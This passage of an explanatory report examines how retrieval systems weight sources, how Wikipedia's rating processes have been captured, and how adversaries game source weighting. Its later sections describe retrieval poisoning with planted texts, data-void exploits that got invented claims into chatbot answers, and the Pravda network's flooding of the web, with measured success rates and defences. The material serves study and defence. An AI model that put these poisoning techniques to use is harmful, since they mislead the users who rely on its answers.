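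Each flag is one reviewer's opinion. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, which is too few to show how often reviewers would agree. Still, the study gives builders a reason to inspect sources separately from answers, because web-search answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse at addressing the question, reading well or avoiding invented facts.

A softer filter checks sources in order of reliability and stops when it has enough answers. RA-RAG stops once four sources have supplied an answer. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this reduced the text the model processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. When Hwang and colleagues instead took the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything relevant, accuracy fell to 68.9%.

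### Reranking

Reranking keeps every source in the index but changes the order. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the question by its source's prior:

score = similarity × source prior

Applying their priors to the four pages about Halvern Bridge gives the following scores:

| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| County council | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.558 |
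| Local newspaper | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.555 |
| Truck-route advice site | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| Drivers' forum | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.332 |

The two pages that give 7.5 tonnes move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. But this depends on treating the truck-route site as a blog. If the builder classed its page as an organisation's report, with a prior of 0.70, it would score 0.637 and come first again. The council's page also has to be among the reranker's candidates, so the system fetches three times as many documents as it needs before it applies the priors.

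In July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon reported a test on 120 health documents and ten questions. The average number of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 2.4 to 3.6 (a Precision@5 of 0.48 to 0.72). Every document had a label giving its type of source, which most web pages lack. The researchers also defined relevance by topic, so the improvement shows that documents from highly rated sources tended to be on topic in this collection, not that the system's answers became more accurate.

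In a more direct test, the researchers planted ten misleading documents in the collection. With the priors, these documents' share of the top five results fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, even though every one was correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. For two of the ten questions, the share rose. The priors were even less effective when the researchers gave misleading documents the labels of better sources.

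The size of the effect depends on how far apart the priors are. On four of the questions, priors that differed by at most 0.25 raised Precision@5 from 0.50 to 0.55, while a spread of 0.65 raised it to 0.80. A spread of 0.89 brought no further gain. The drawback of a wide spread is that, with priors of 0.90 and 0.30, a government page can outrank an AI-written one that is nearly three times as similar to the question.

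Lu and colleagues add the two quantities instead of multiplying them:

score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much reliability counts. Suppose α is 0.5. A council page about bin collections, with a relevance of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.95, scores 0.55. The truck-route site's page on the bridge, with a relevance of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.25, scores 0.525, so the driver would get the page about bins. Multiplying relevance by reliability instead gives the bins page about 0.14 and the bridge page 0.20, so the bridge page would rank higher.

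Lu and colleagues found a similar problem. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 improved accuracy, but at 1.0, where only reliability counted, accuracy fell to about 34%. The reliability scores also helped much less when each of the six sources held different documents, raising accuracy only from 28.7% to 30.6%. The researchers suggest that the system had favoured irrelevant documents from the cleanest source.

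### Instructions, labels and training

Telling the model which sources to prefer takes only a few lines of text, but the effect may be small. Evrópuvefur's web-search prompt listed trusted websites and advised against using blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. The Icelandic study ran the 287 questions with and without this guidance. Listed websites received 21% of the citations with it and 12% without it. Unlisted sites can also be reliable, so these figures show how closely the model followed the guidance rather than how trustworthy its sources were.

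If the builder had enforced the list by deleting every citation to an unlisted site, fewer than one citation per answer would have remained on average. Searching only the listed sites might have produced more, but the calculation suggests how far the model was from following the list.

The way the system returned its citations may have mattered more than the guidance. In the version the students reviewed, the model wrote its references as ordinary text and never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the experiment, the model filled in a structured list of citations and cited RÚV 50 times with the guidance and 50 times without it. Both versions used the same model and questions and nearly the same prompt, and the runs were a few days apart. A builder who measures which sources a system cites should therefore measure again after any change, even one that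 seems to affect only the format.

Another option is to put a rating next to each passage, so that the model does not have to match websites against a list. *CrEst* (2025) estimates the credibility of the retrieved documents and labels each one low, medium or high in the prompt. If the developer can alter the model's internal calculations, the method can instead use the scores to edit the *attention mask*. The mask controls how much the model can draw on each part of the prompt, so editing it has an effect even if the model would have ignored a label.

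Developers can also train a model to respond to credibility labels, a method that Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* and called credibility-aware generation. If the model learns what "low credibility" means rather than which publishers to distrust, developers can update CNET's label after a change of ownership without retraining the model. But they still need a way to assign the labels. Hwang and colleagues object that labels based on reputation do not work for obscure sources and may not match a source's actual reliability.

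### Weighted voting

If the system draws a separate answer from each source, it can combine the answers by a weighted vote. Suppose one source, which is right 95% of the time, reports that a bridge is open, and three others, each right 70% of the time, report that it is closed. If the percentages are used as weights, "closed" wins by 210 to 95.

Bayes' rule gives the opposite result. If the sources make their mistakes independently and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the report of an open bridge has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. The other three reports each have a ratio of 70/30, and together these multiply to about 12.7. The odds are therefore about 3 to 2 that the bridge is open.

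Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is what a vote needs. The right weight for a source that is correct with probability p is its *log-odds*:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best source gets a weight of 2.94 and each of the others 0.85, so "open" wins by 2.94 to 2.54. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the formula to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors if the sources are independent, the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the true values of p are known. When one answer is more likely from the start, the builder can add the logarithm of its prior odds to its total, but undetected copying between sources is harder to correct for.

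RA-RAG's weights rise linearly with reliability, whereas log-odds rise steeply as p approaches 1. With these four sources, RA-RAG's formula would give the best one a weight of 2.8 and the other three a combined weight of 5.4, so it would choose "closed". The vote in the earlier table that used true reliabilities also had linear weights, so RA-RAG may have matched that vote and still done worse than the best possible one.

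Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the formula to questions with K possible answers:

w = ln((K − 1) × p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 40% of the time is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so its weight is −0.41. If there are eleven possible weight limits, the same source is much better than guessing, and its weight is 1.90. Like the copy-detection method, the formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, which they often aren't. Ai and colleagues also show that a simple majority is the best rule when every source is equally accurate. At the other extreme, one source may have a weight at least as large as all the others combined, as in the example of the open bridge, and then the system might as well follow that source alone.

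In practice, a builder has to estimate p from a limited number of checks. Berend and Kontorovich show that no single rule is then best for every possible set of true reliabilities. A source that passed all of its 20 checks would have an estimated p of 1 and an infinite weight, so no number of other sources could outvote it. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. For a yes-or-no question, 20 correct answers out of 20 then give odds of 21 to 1 and a weight of 3.0, while 200 out of 200 give odds of 201 to 1 and a weight of 5.3. A source with no record gets odds of 1 to 1 and a weight of zero, so its vote does not count until somebody has checked it.

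## How a rating system can be captured, and how Wikipedia resists

Every method of weighting sources relies on people to write the table of trust scores, pick the questions for testing sources or choose which editors' behaviour a program should learn from. A group with a stake in the ratings can capture them by taking control of those people or their procedure.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) takes the idea of capture from political economists who study states. A firm has captured a state when it shapes the "basic rules of the game" for its own benefit, whereas a firm that gets officials to apply an existing law in its favour has only influence.

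Suppose a panel of ten volunteers rates sources on road bridges and gives a hauliers' magazine a higher rating than it deserves. The panel has been captured if the hauliers' association recruited six of its members, who then changed the rules so that only they could admit new ones. The same rating could have other causes. If most members drive lorries and share the magazine's outlook, the cause is ordinary bias. If seven members studied the evidence, reached the wrong conclusion and outvoted the other three, it is an honest mistake. If the magazine printed official-looking tables that nobody checked, it is gaming, which requires no allies on the panel.

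The rating is equally wrong in each case, so a builder who sees only the rating cannot tell them apart. The panel's conduct is better evidence. Capture is more likely if:

- people who disagree with the group lose their right to take part;
- the group enforces the rules more strictly against opponents than against allies;
- nobody can appeal to a person or body that the group did not choose.

The removal of dissenters is weak evidence of capture by itself, because some people who complain about bias also break the rules. It helps to compare critics and supporters who broke the same rule equally badly. If moderators blocked 12 of 20 such critics but only 3 of 20 such supporters, the rule probably isn't the real reason they blocked the critics.

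### Croatian Wikipedia

Each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions mostly governs itself. Its editors write their own policies and choose their own *administrators*, the volunteers who can block other editors. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right accounts of history. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's assessment that the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

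The best-known example concerns Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia's article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave known denialists' low death tolls the same weight as professional historians' estimates. A group that controls who may edit can create this false balance without changing the neutrality policy.

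The edition showed all three signs of capture. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted new text on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style. Even in June 2021, the edition's page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one, so editors had to take their complaints outside the edition.

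That route was very slow. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that editors had complained since about 2007 and that the press had covered the problem since 2010. In November 2020, volunteers banned the group's leader from every edition, partly for using false accounts. Other administrators also lost their positions. The Foundation's assessment, by an anonymous outside expert, came out in June 2021, after volunteers had done most of the work. The expert warned that the banned administrators might return under new names, and suggested that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with the Serbian and Bosnian editions, or even merge with them.

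Serbian Wikipedia had a similar readership to the Croatian edition and also attracted nationalists, but no group took it over. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people to find out why. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled an early policy of making anyone who edited for a month an administrator. On the Croatian edition, promotion depended on personal ties to the group that took over. Another Serbian Wikipedia editor estimated that liberals and right-wingers were about equally numerous there, so neither side could easily run the site alone. The Serbian edition also had written rules for removing administrators, and a local charity drew outside attention to it.

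The Serbian edition had both open recruitment and firm rules, and the Croatian one had neither, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The study also lacks the Croatian group's account, because two former administrators did not reply to the researchers.

A builder could adopt a captured edition's judgments without noticing. The classifier that D'Ignazi and colleagues trained on edit histories treats long-lasting citations as a sign of reliability, so it would tend to give a source a high score if the Croatian group had protected it for nine years.

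### The Holocaust in Poland

English Wikipedia has far more editors, but a determined group might still control a subject that few others follow closely. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a handful of editors of doing this to articles about Poland. The two historians examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and administrative pages, and interviewed editors. They concluded that over a decade the group had played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated the role of Poles in saving Jews and blamed Jews for their own persecution.

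Three of the accused editors disputed the charges in published replies, which prchiz.pl's *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) links to. One of them, Piotr Konieczny, replied in the Polish newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza*. Intent is probably the hardest part of the charge to prove. Discussion pages show which sources an editor defended, but an editor who sincerely believed a nationalist historian would leave much the same record as one who knew the historian was wrong.

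The accused editors did not control Wikipedia's own newspaper, the Signpost. It published a favourable review of the essay, by another writer, in a research newsletter that Konieczny co-writes.

The essay also prompted Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the worst disputes between editors, to take up the matter in March 2023. *"World War II and the history of Jews in Poland" case* (Bri, 2023) reported that one arbitrator cited a "scholarly rebuke". The committee examined only how editors had behaved. It declined to rule on the disputed history or on the essay's factual claims, according to *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* (Bri, 2023).

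In May, the committee barred three editors from the subject and allowed them to appeal after a year. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that two of them had been accused of distortion, while the third had tried to correct the distortions and was barred for incivility. Most arbitrators voted against banning one of the accused from Wikipedia altogether, despite finding repeated violations.

The committee also strengthened an existing restriction on sources, set out in its *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*. The restriction favours peer-reviewed articles, academic books from reputable publishers and articles from reputable institutions. If anyone removes a source of another kind, nobody may restore it until editors agree, either on the article's talk page or at the reliable sources noticeboard. Ordinarily, two stubborn editors could keep a weak source in an article by restoring it whenever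 someone removed it, but under this restriction they have to persuade other people first.

This rule works well against nationalist blogs, and arbitrators can enforce it without judging history. It is less useful when a government runs its own research institute. According to Grabowski and Klein, Poland's Institute of National Remembrance has more than 2,500 employees, over 400 of them with doctorates, and an agenda of clearing the country's reputation. Editors still have to decide whether such a body counts as a "reputable institution", which is close to the question they were already fighting about.

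### Governments and language editions

In September 2021, the Foundation itself intervened on Chinese-language Wikipedia, announcing bans on a number of people, including administrators, over what it called "infiltration concerns". European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* says the investigation had lasted nearly a year. Kharazian and colleagues recount reporters' allegations that the administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, interfered in elections for administrators and harassed other volunteers, in one case to the point of physical assault.

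A pro-Beijing viewpoint doesn't prove that anyone took orders from the Chinese government. But the government had already limited who could take part by blocking the Chinese edition in 2015 and the whole site in 2019. Editors who wanted to outvote the group would have found fewer allies inside the country.

A government can also influence an edition without having agents among its editors. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, perhaps because no other outlets cover many local subjects. That would be dependence rather than capture. But foreign broadcasters and exiles also publish in Persian, so scarcity may not explain all of this reliance. Capture would be the better explanation if editors who challenged the state outlets kept losing their accounts.

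Wikipedia's language editions do not automatically share source ratings either. The European-Security article describes a pilot study of four pro-Kremlin outlets, including SouthFront and NewsFront, both of which English Wikipedia has blacklisted. In 2022, pro-Russian disinformation sites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted were still cited in the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions. A system that answers in Spanish and trusts whatever Spanish Wikipedia cites would not benefit from the English editors' work.

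### Capture or learning?

A change on English Wikipedia is much harder to classify. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, Steinsson (2023) tracked the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects that attract conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or extremism. He rated each version on a five-step scale, from treating a fringe view as normal to debunking it outright. Over the years the articles moved toward debunking, and none moved the other way. In the homeopathy article, editors used to report what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 they described homeopathy as pseudoscientific in the first line.

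Wikipedia's neutrality rule had always been vague enough to allow either version. Steinsson argues that its interpretation changed because of which editors stayed. Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 led to sanctions mainly against editors who wanted more room for fringe views. Their opponents gained experience and influence, and helped write new guidelines on sources and fringe theories. Some of the losing editors kept fighting until administrators banned them, while others left or adapted. By 2017, too few of them remained to block the decision against the *Daily Mail*, and editors deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years.

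Steinsson considers other explanations, such as the political shocks of 2016 or an influx of new editors. He rejects the political shocks because the change began much earlier, and the influx because newcomers usually have to adopt the established editors' reading of the rules.

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour the larger group. Wikipedia generally lets an editor undo other people's changes to a page no more than three times in a day. Five allies can therefore remove an opponent's sentence 15 times between them, while the opponent can restore it only three times. The opponent will exceed the limit first, and an administrator who then blocks them will be applying the same rule to everyone.

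This partly fits the description of capture, since dissenters disappeared and the winners reshaped the basic rules. But the arguments were public, some winners also received sanctions, and many of the losers left by choice. The process alone can't show whether this was capture, because a camp that was wrong about the facts could have won in much the same way.

A better test is whether the winners' view agrees with evidence they do not control. On homeopathy it does, because the results of clinical trials do not depend on who edits Wikipedia, so that change was learning. Political news is harder to judge. Steinsson puts editors who were more supportive of conservatism in the same camp as those who supported conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The editors who won the argument over homeopathy also became numerous enough to decide how to rate the *New York Post*, but being right about homeopathy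 is weak evidence that they were right about the *Post*. The change in political sourcing could be learning, capture or some of each, and only checking the outlets' error rates would show which.

Larry Sanger, who drafted the neutrality rule, has condemned how editors now interpret it. WHP 580's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026) reported that Wikipedia blocked him in June 2026. He had tried to start a project on "intellectual diversity" and to recruit his followers to help change the rules. In July, Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, defended the ban in an article in Techdirt's *wikimedia foundation* collection, arguing that Sanger was free to propose the project but had broken rules meant to keep discussions fair.

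Such rules are justified because without them the person with the most followers would win every argument. But Sanger is a prominent dissenter, and Gustafson is defending a community she belongs to. Whether the ban was fair depends partly on how Wikipedia has treated editors who recruited allies for more popular proposals.

### The defences and how they fail

Wikipedia keeps nearly every edit and argument in public, which allowed Steinsson to reconstruct disputes years later, as did Grabowski and Klein. The Croatian administrators got around this by deciding matters in private chats on services such as Discord and Telegram, then presenting a united position on the site. An archive also helps only when somebody acts on it, which on Croatian Wikipedia took about 13 years from the first complaints.

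When an uninvolved editor closes a discussion, the participants can't declare themselves the winners. But an editor counts as uninvolved just by having taken no part in that dispute. If most editors who hold one opinion have left, nearly every available closer will hold the other, and even a scrupulous closer can weigh only the arguments that people made.

Under the conflict-of-interest rules, editors should disclose any payment and should generally suggest changes instead of making them. But an anonymous editor can choose not to disclose an employer. The rules also do little against ideological groups, whose members may be unpaid.

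Volunteers called *checkusers* can inspect technical data, such as the internet addresses behind accounts, to catch one person posing as several. During the Polish case, the Arbitration Committee blocked an editor who turned out to be using a second account. These checks can't expose ten real people who coordinate, and they fail if the group appoints the checkusers. One interviewee told Kharazian and colleagues that a leading Croatian administrator had installed two friendly checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data.

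Editing restrictions, such as topic bans, can stop a fight without anyone having to decide who was right, so they sometimes remove the editor who was right. They also hurt a lone critic more than a group, because a group can carry on after losing a member.

A small group would struggle to take over the Arbitration Committee, because its members are elected by secret ballot and between 1,500 and 2,200 editors voted in most of the recent elections that Steinsson counted. The committee's weakness is that it refuses to judge content. In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, Klein called Wikipedia's safeguards against disinformation "scarily ineffective" and criticised the committee for ignoring false statements. She has a point, because an editor who misuses sources may outlast the editor correcting them by being more polite. But a committee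 that could settle historical questions would be a far more valuable target for capture, and its members would need expertise in every subject that came before them.

When an edition cannot correct itself, the Foundation or volunteers with powers across all editions may step in. They rarely do, and often they can't read the language. A complaint about Azerbaijani Wikipedia alleged that administrators misused blocks, made decisions in private chat groups and allowed revisionism about the Armenian Genocide. It closed in July 2019 after one administrator was removed, although a volunteer overseeing the case acknowledged that the problems went deeper. After the Croatian case, a senior Foundation official told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand" the risks of splitting one language community into several editions.

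### Pressure from outside

People who can't take over a rating process may try to frighten the raters instead. Techdirt's *Heritage Foundation Presentation Details Plans To Doxx And Target Wikipeda Editors* (2025) reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, planned to identify and target Wikipedia editors it accused of "abusing their position".

In August 2025, Republicans James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation alleging bias and demanding information about editors. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to the inquiry, argued in *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Legislators could have a legitimate interest in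 whether foreign governments manipulate Wikipedia, but they could study that without learning the names of volunteers who rate newspapers. The committee's investigation was still in the news when Wikipedia blocked Sanger in June 2026.

Threats can change a rating without anyone gaining control of the process. If 60 editors support a rating and 40 oppose it, the majority disappears once 20 supporters decide that commenting isn't worth the risk to their jobs. The remaining editors may all be honest, and the archive will show an orderly discussion that ended in a tie.

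Anonymity protects editors from this kind of pressure, but it also makes paid editors harder to discover. Threats also compromise the raters' impartiality. English Wikipedia has deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation as a source. Editors may have excellent grounds for that, but whenever they review the rating, they will be judging an organisation that planned to expose them.

### Who could capture an AI company's ratings

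A few employees may set an AI company's source ratings, and a small change to one rating can alter an answer. In the earlier reranking example, the council's page on Halvern Bridge came first with a score of 0.558. If someone raised the truck-route site's prior from 0.50 to 0.62, its page would score 0.91 × 0.62, or about 0.564. The false limit of 18 tonnes would return to first place, and a driver would see no sign that the rating had changed.

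Several parties might want such a change. If the truck-route site became an advertiser, the sales department could ask for the site's rating to be reviewed. CNET's owners put similar pressure on staff to favour advertisers. A publisher that licenses its articles to the company could ask for prominence as part of the deal. Even if it didn't, the company would have a reason to use material it had already paid for. An owner with strong political views could order a new rating without having to infiltrate anything.

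Governments can use the law to capture a rating system. Grabowski and Klein describe a 2018 Polish law that penalised people who blamed Polish society for Nazi crimes. A company that wanted to avoid trouble under such a law might quietly give less weight to historians whose work the law threatened, even if no official asked it to.

The company has some protections that Wikipedia lacks. It knows who its raters are, so none of them can vote twice under a false name, and it can require them to declare their shareholdings. These measures help against infiltrators and dishonest employees, but they don't protect the ratings from the company's management.

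Most of Wikipedia's other defences depend on outsiders, and a company with private ratings has no equivalent unless it creates one. Without a public archive, nobody can compare a publisher's weight before and after a licensing deal. A newspaper that loses its place in the ranking may not even know that it has a rating, let alone how to appeal. The company has no elected committee, and no parallel edition whose editors might notice a problem. An employee who thinks the truck-route site's new prior is too high can object to a manager, but that manager may report to the executive who sold the advertising.

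## How adversaries can game source weighting

Someone can game a weighting rule by faking a page's relevance, the number of sources behind a claim or a publisher's reputation. For example, a hauliers' association that fails to get its people onto a rating panel can make its magazine look like the kind of source the panel trusts. An adversary can also plant a claim on a site that already has a high weight.

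### When gaming pays

Gaming makes money when changing the answers is worth more than the necessary weight costs:

questions asked × share of answers changed × value of each change > cost of the weight

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, imagine a parent asking an assistant whether "Ulvexa", an invented food supplement, is safe for a child. Suppose 5,000 people ask about it each month, the seller's page changes 30% of the answers, and each change earns the seller £2 on average. The seller would earn £3,000 a month, enough to recover the cost of a £500 old web address with a good reputation in five days. The truck-route site might earn a penny for each answer it changes. If 40 people a month ask about Halvern Bridge and the site also changes 30% of the answers, the same £500 would bring in 12p a month. A weighting rule that is safe enough for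 bridge limits can therefore be unsafe for supplements.

Some attackers want something other than money. A government may care a great deal about what foreigners believe about a war, and a person with a grudge may put an unreasonable amount of effort into one page.

Rewarding a signal also tends to make it less informative. Suppose 60% of careful health sites and 10% of careless ones name a doctor who reviewed the article. Naming a doctor then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the site being careful. If builders of retrieval systems start to reward this, and the share rises to 50% among careless sites but stays at 60% among careful ones, the ratio falls to 1.2. A builder who tests a signal only on pages written before anyone rewarded it will overestimate how well it works afterwards.

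### Faking relevance

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers planted five false texts per question in a collection of millions of texts, and the model gave the wrong answer they had chosen 90% of the time. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of such attacks, each planted text had one part that made the retriever fetch it and another that led the model to the wrong answer.

A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), objects that this works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. But one planted text is enough if none of the other passages answers the question. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on a small Llama model that received five passages per question. On one set of 100 questions, the wrong answer appeared in 17 replies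 before the attack, 60 with one planted text per question and 96 with five.

Some of those replies only mentioned the wrong answer, perhaps to reject it. For the attack with one planted text, a second language model classified 35 of the 100 replies as endorsing the wrong answer and gave no clear verdict on nine others.

Dahal and Xiong also tested several defences:

- **Unusual scores.** Two detectors looked for unusual gaps or spread in the passages' similarity scores. With one planted text per question, each caught 59 of the 60 affected replies. With five, they caught none of the 96, presumably because the planted texts all scored alike and nothing stood out.
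- **Combining separate answers.** Another defence drew answers from the passages separately and combined their keywords. With five planted texts, 71% of the replies still endorsed the wrong answer, among the questions on which the judge reached a clear verdict.
- **Filtering.** A system called TrustRAG removes suspicious passages and then compares the rest with what the model learned in training. It cut endorsements from 35 to 11 with one planted text, and did nearly as well with five. But the judge could not tell whether 147 of its 200 replies to ordinary questions were correct, so the cost of this protection is unknown.
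- **A warning.** Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

Other defences act on the retriever. In *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), an attack that reworded texts until they matched the question succeeded 90% of the time on one retriever. The paper's defences cut this to 2% or less. These defences may work less well against an attacker who designs texts to evade them. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combinations of defences did best but still left some risk.

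These researchers placed the texts in the collection themselves. An outsider would have to break into a firm's private files to do that, whereas anyone can publish a web page.

Source weights limit how high a page can score through relevance alone. In the earlier reranking example, the council's page on Halvern Bridge scored 0.558. A planted page from an unknown site with a prior of 0.35 could score at most 0.35, even if it matched the question perfectly. But if the council had published nothing, the planted page might rank first with that score.

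### Questions with no good answer online

A *data void* is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable information. Guerra and colleagues tested how easily somebody could fill one. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as a reason why small aircraft at an air show were all red, checked that the web had almost nothing on them, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

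The page's content or a link to the page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The choice of assistant and the tone of the question made no reliable difference. The study cost $1,080.

The site hosting the page mattered much more. Pages on an established domain, more than six years old and with links from other sites, appeared in 56% of answers. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that they left for search engines to discover never appeared in 135 attempts. These results don't show that the domain's age alone made the difference, because the established site differed from the new ones in several ways. ChatGPT showed no preference for the established site, using 38% of its pages and 43% of those on the submitted new sites. For that assistant, the attacker's main task was getting pages into the search index, which takes little effort.

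Only 27% of the answers that used a planted page included any warning about it. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones.

A reporter got a similar result with less effort. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the BBC's Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own site that named him the top hot-dog-eating technology journalist. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Claude did not.

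Both tests used questions that few people would ask unprompted. The maker of Ulvexa would first have to get parents to search for that name, perhaps by praising it on a parenting forum, which makes the attack harder. But Guerra and colleagues published only one page per claim, and several pages that seemed to confirm one another might have worked better.

A small industry already advises publishers on how to get into AI answers, a practice called *generative engine optimisation*. Guerra and colleagues cite an early study in which adding citations to a page that ranked fifth raised its presence in answers by up to 115%. They also examined which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for difficult research questions. Pages with accurate technical terms, statistics and citations did better, and pages stuffed with keywords were less likely to be retrieved. Pages that named their author or organisation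 and gave a date were also slightly less likely to be retrieved, so an honest publisher may gain nothing from saying who wrote a page.

These are correlations, and the field test gave them little support. Guerra and colleagues included five of the most promising features in 46 of their 56 pages and left them out of the other ten. They found no effect, and could rule out a doubling of the odds of success. When a page has no competitors, its wording probably matters less than whether the search engine has found it. Wording may matter more on subjects with many competing pages, which the field test did not cover.

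### Faking numbers: the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. One English-language site, for example, had about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard therefore believes the articles are meant for search engines and language models, a tactic known as *LLM grooming*.

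A system that counts pages would treat 150 copies of one report as 150 confirmations, and the repetition may also sway the language model.

NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test and found a rate of 5%. Much of the difference comes from how the two tests were designed.

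| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a note of caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

One of NewsGuard's prompts, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", falsely assumed that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it and told the chatbot to begin its answer with yes or no. A third of NewsGuard's prompts also imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Those prompts are a reasonable test of what a propagandist could extract, but weak evidence of what an ordinary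 reader would see.

The rates at which chatbots repeated false claims differ by a factor of nearly seven between the two studies, but the rates at which they linked to the network differ by a factor of only about 1.5. The chatbots seem to have found Pravda pages at fairly similar rates in both studies, which suggests that question wording and scoring account for most of the gap in repeated claims. The comparison is rough because the studies used different chatbots, and two of NewsGuard's ten never cite sources.

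Alyukov and colleagues also looked at which questions produced links to Pravda sites. They found 20 links in 160 answers to obscure questions based on the network's own stories, 14 in 160 answers to questions taken from NewsGuard, and none in 96 answers about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. They conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does. If grooming worked, they argue, the links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

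The pattern is fairly convincing, although it rests on only three widely reported claims and nearly all the links came from one chatbot, Copilot. But voids and grooming seem to overlap as explanations, because somebody can fill a void on purpose, as Guerra and colleagues did. An article in Lawfare argues that both happen. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda's sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so the network does not appear to be targeting voids. A network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day may not need to target them, since some of its articles will cover subjects nobody else has written about.

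For most questions, then, the network probably has little effect, and its articles matter mainly where good reporting is missing. A builder can block its sites, although NewsGuard warns that new ones keep appearing and that the same claims remain available from the original outlets. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, including cases where they gave no real answer, down from 52% in March. Some of the improvement could come from testing different claims.

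Blocking a site at the search stage does not remove what a model has already learned from it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the American think tank Atlantic Council, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models but could not test for an effect, because the large open model it used had finished training before most of them existed.

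That model could reproduce, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. It could not reproduce another Russian operation's articles, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Chinese sites in a third operation stored their articles in a form the archive's crawler couldn't read. Whether propaganda gets into a model seems to depend a good deal on luck and on how the websites are built.

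### Buying or renting a reputation

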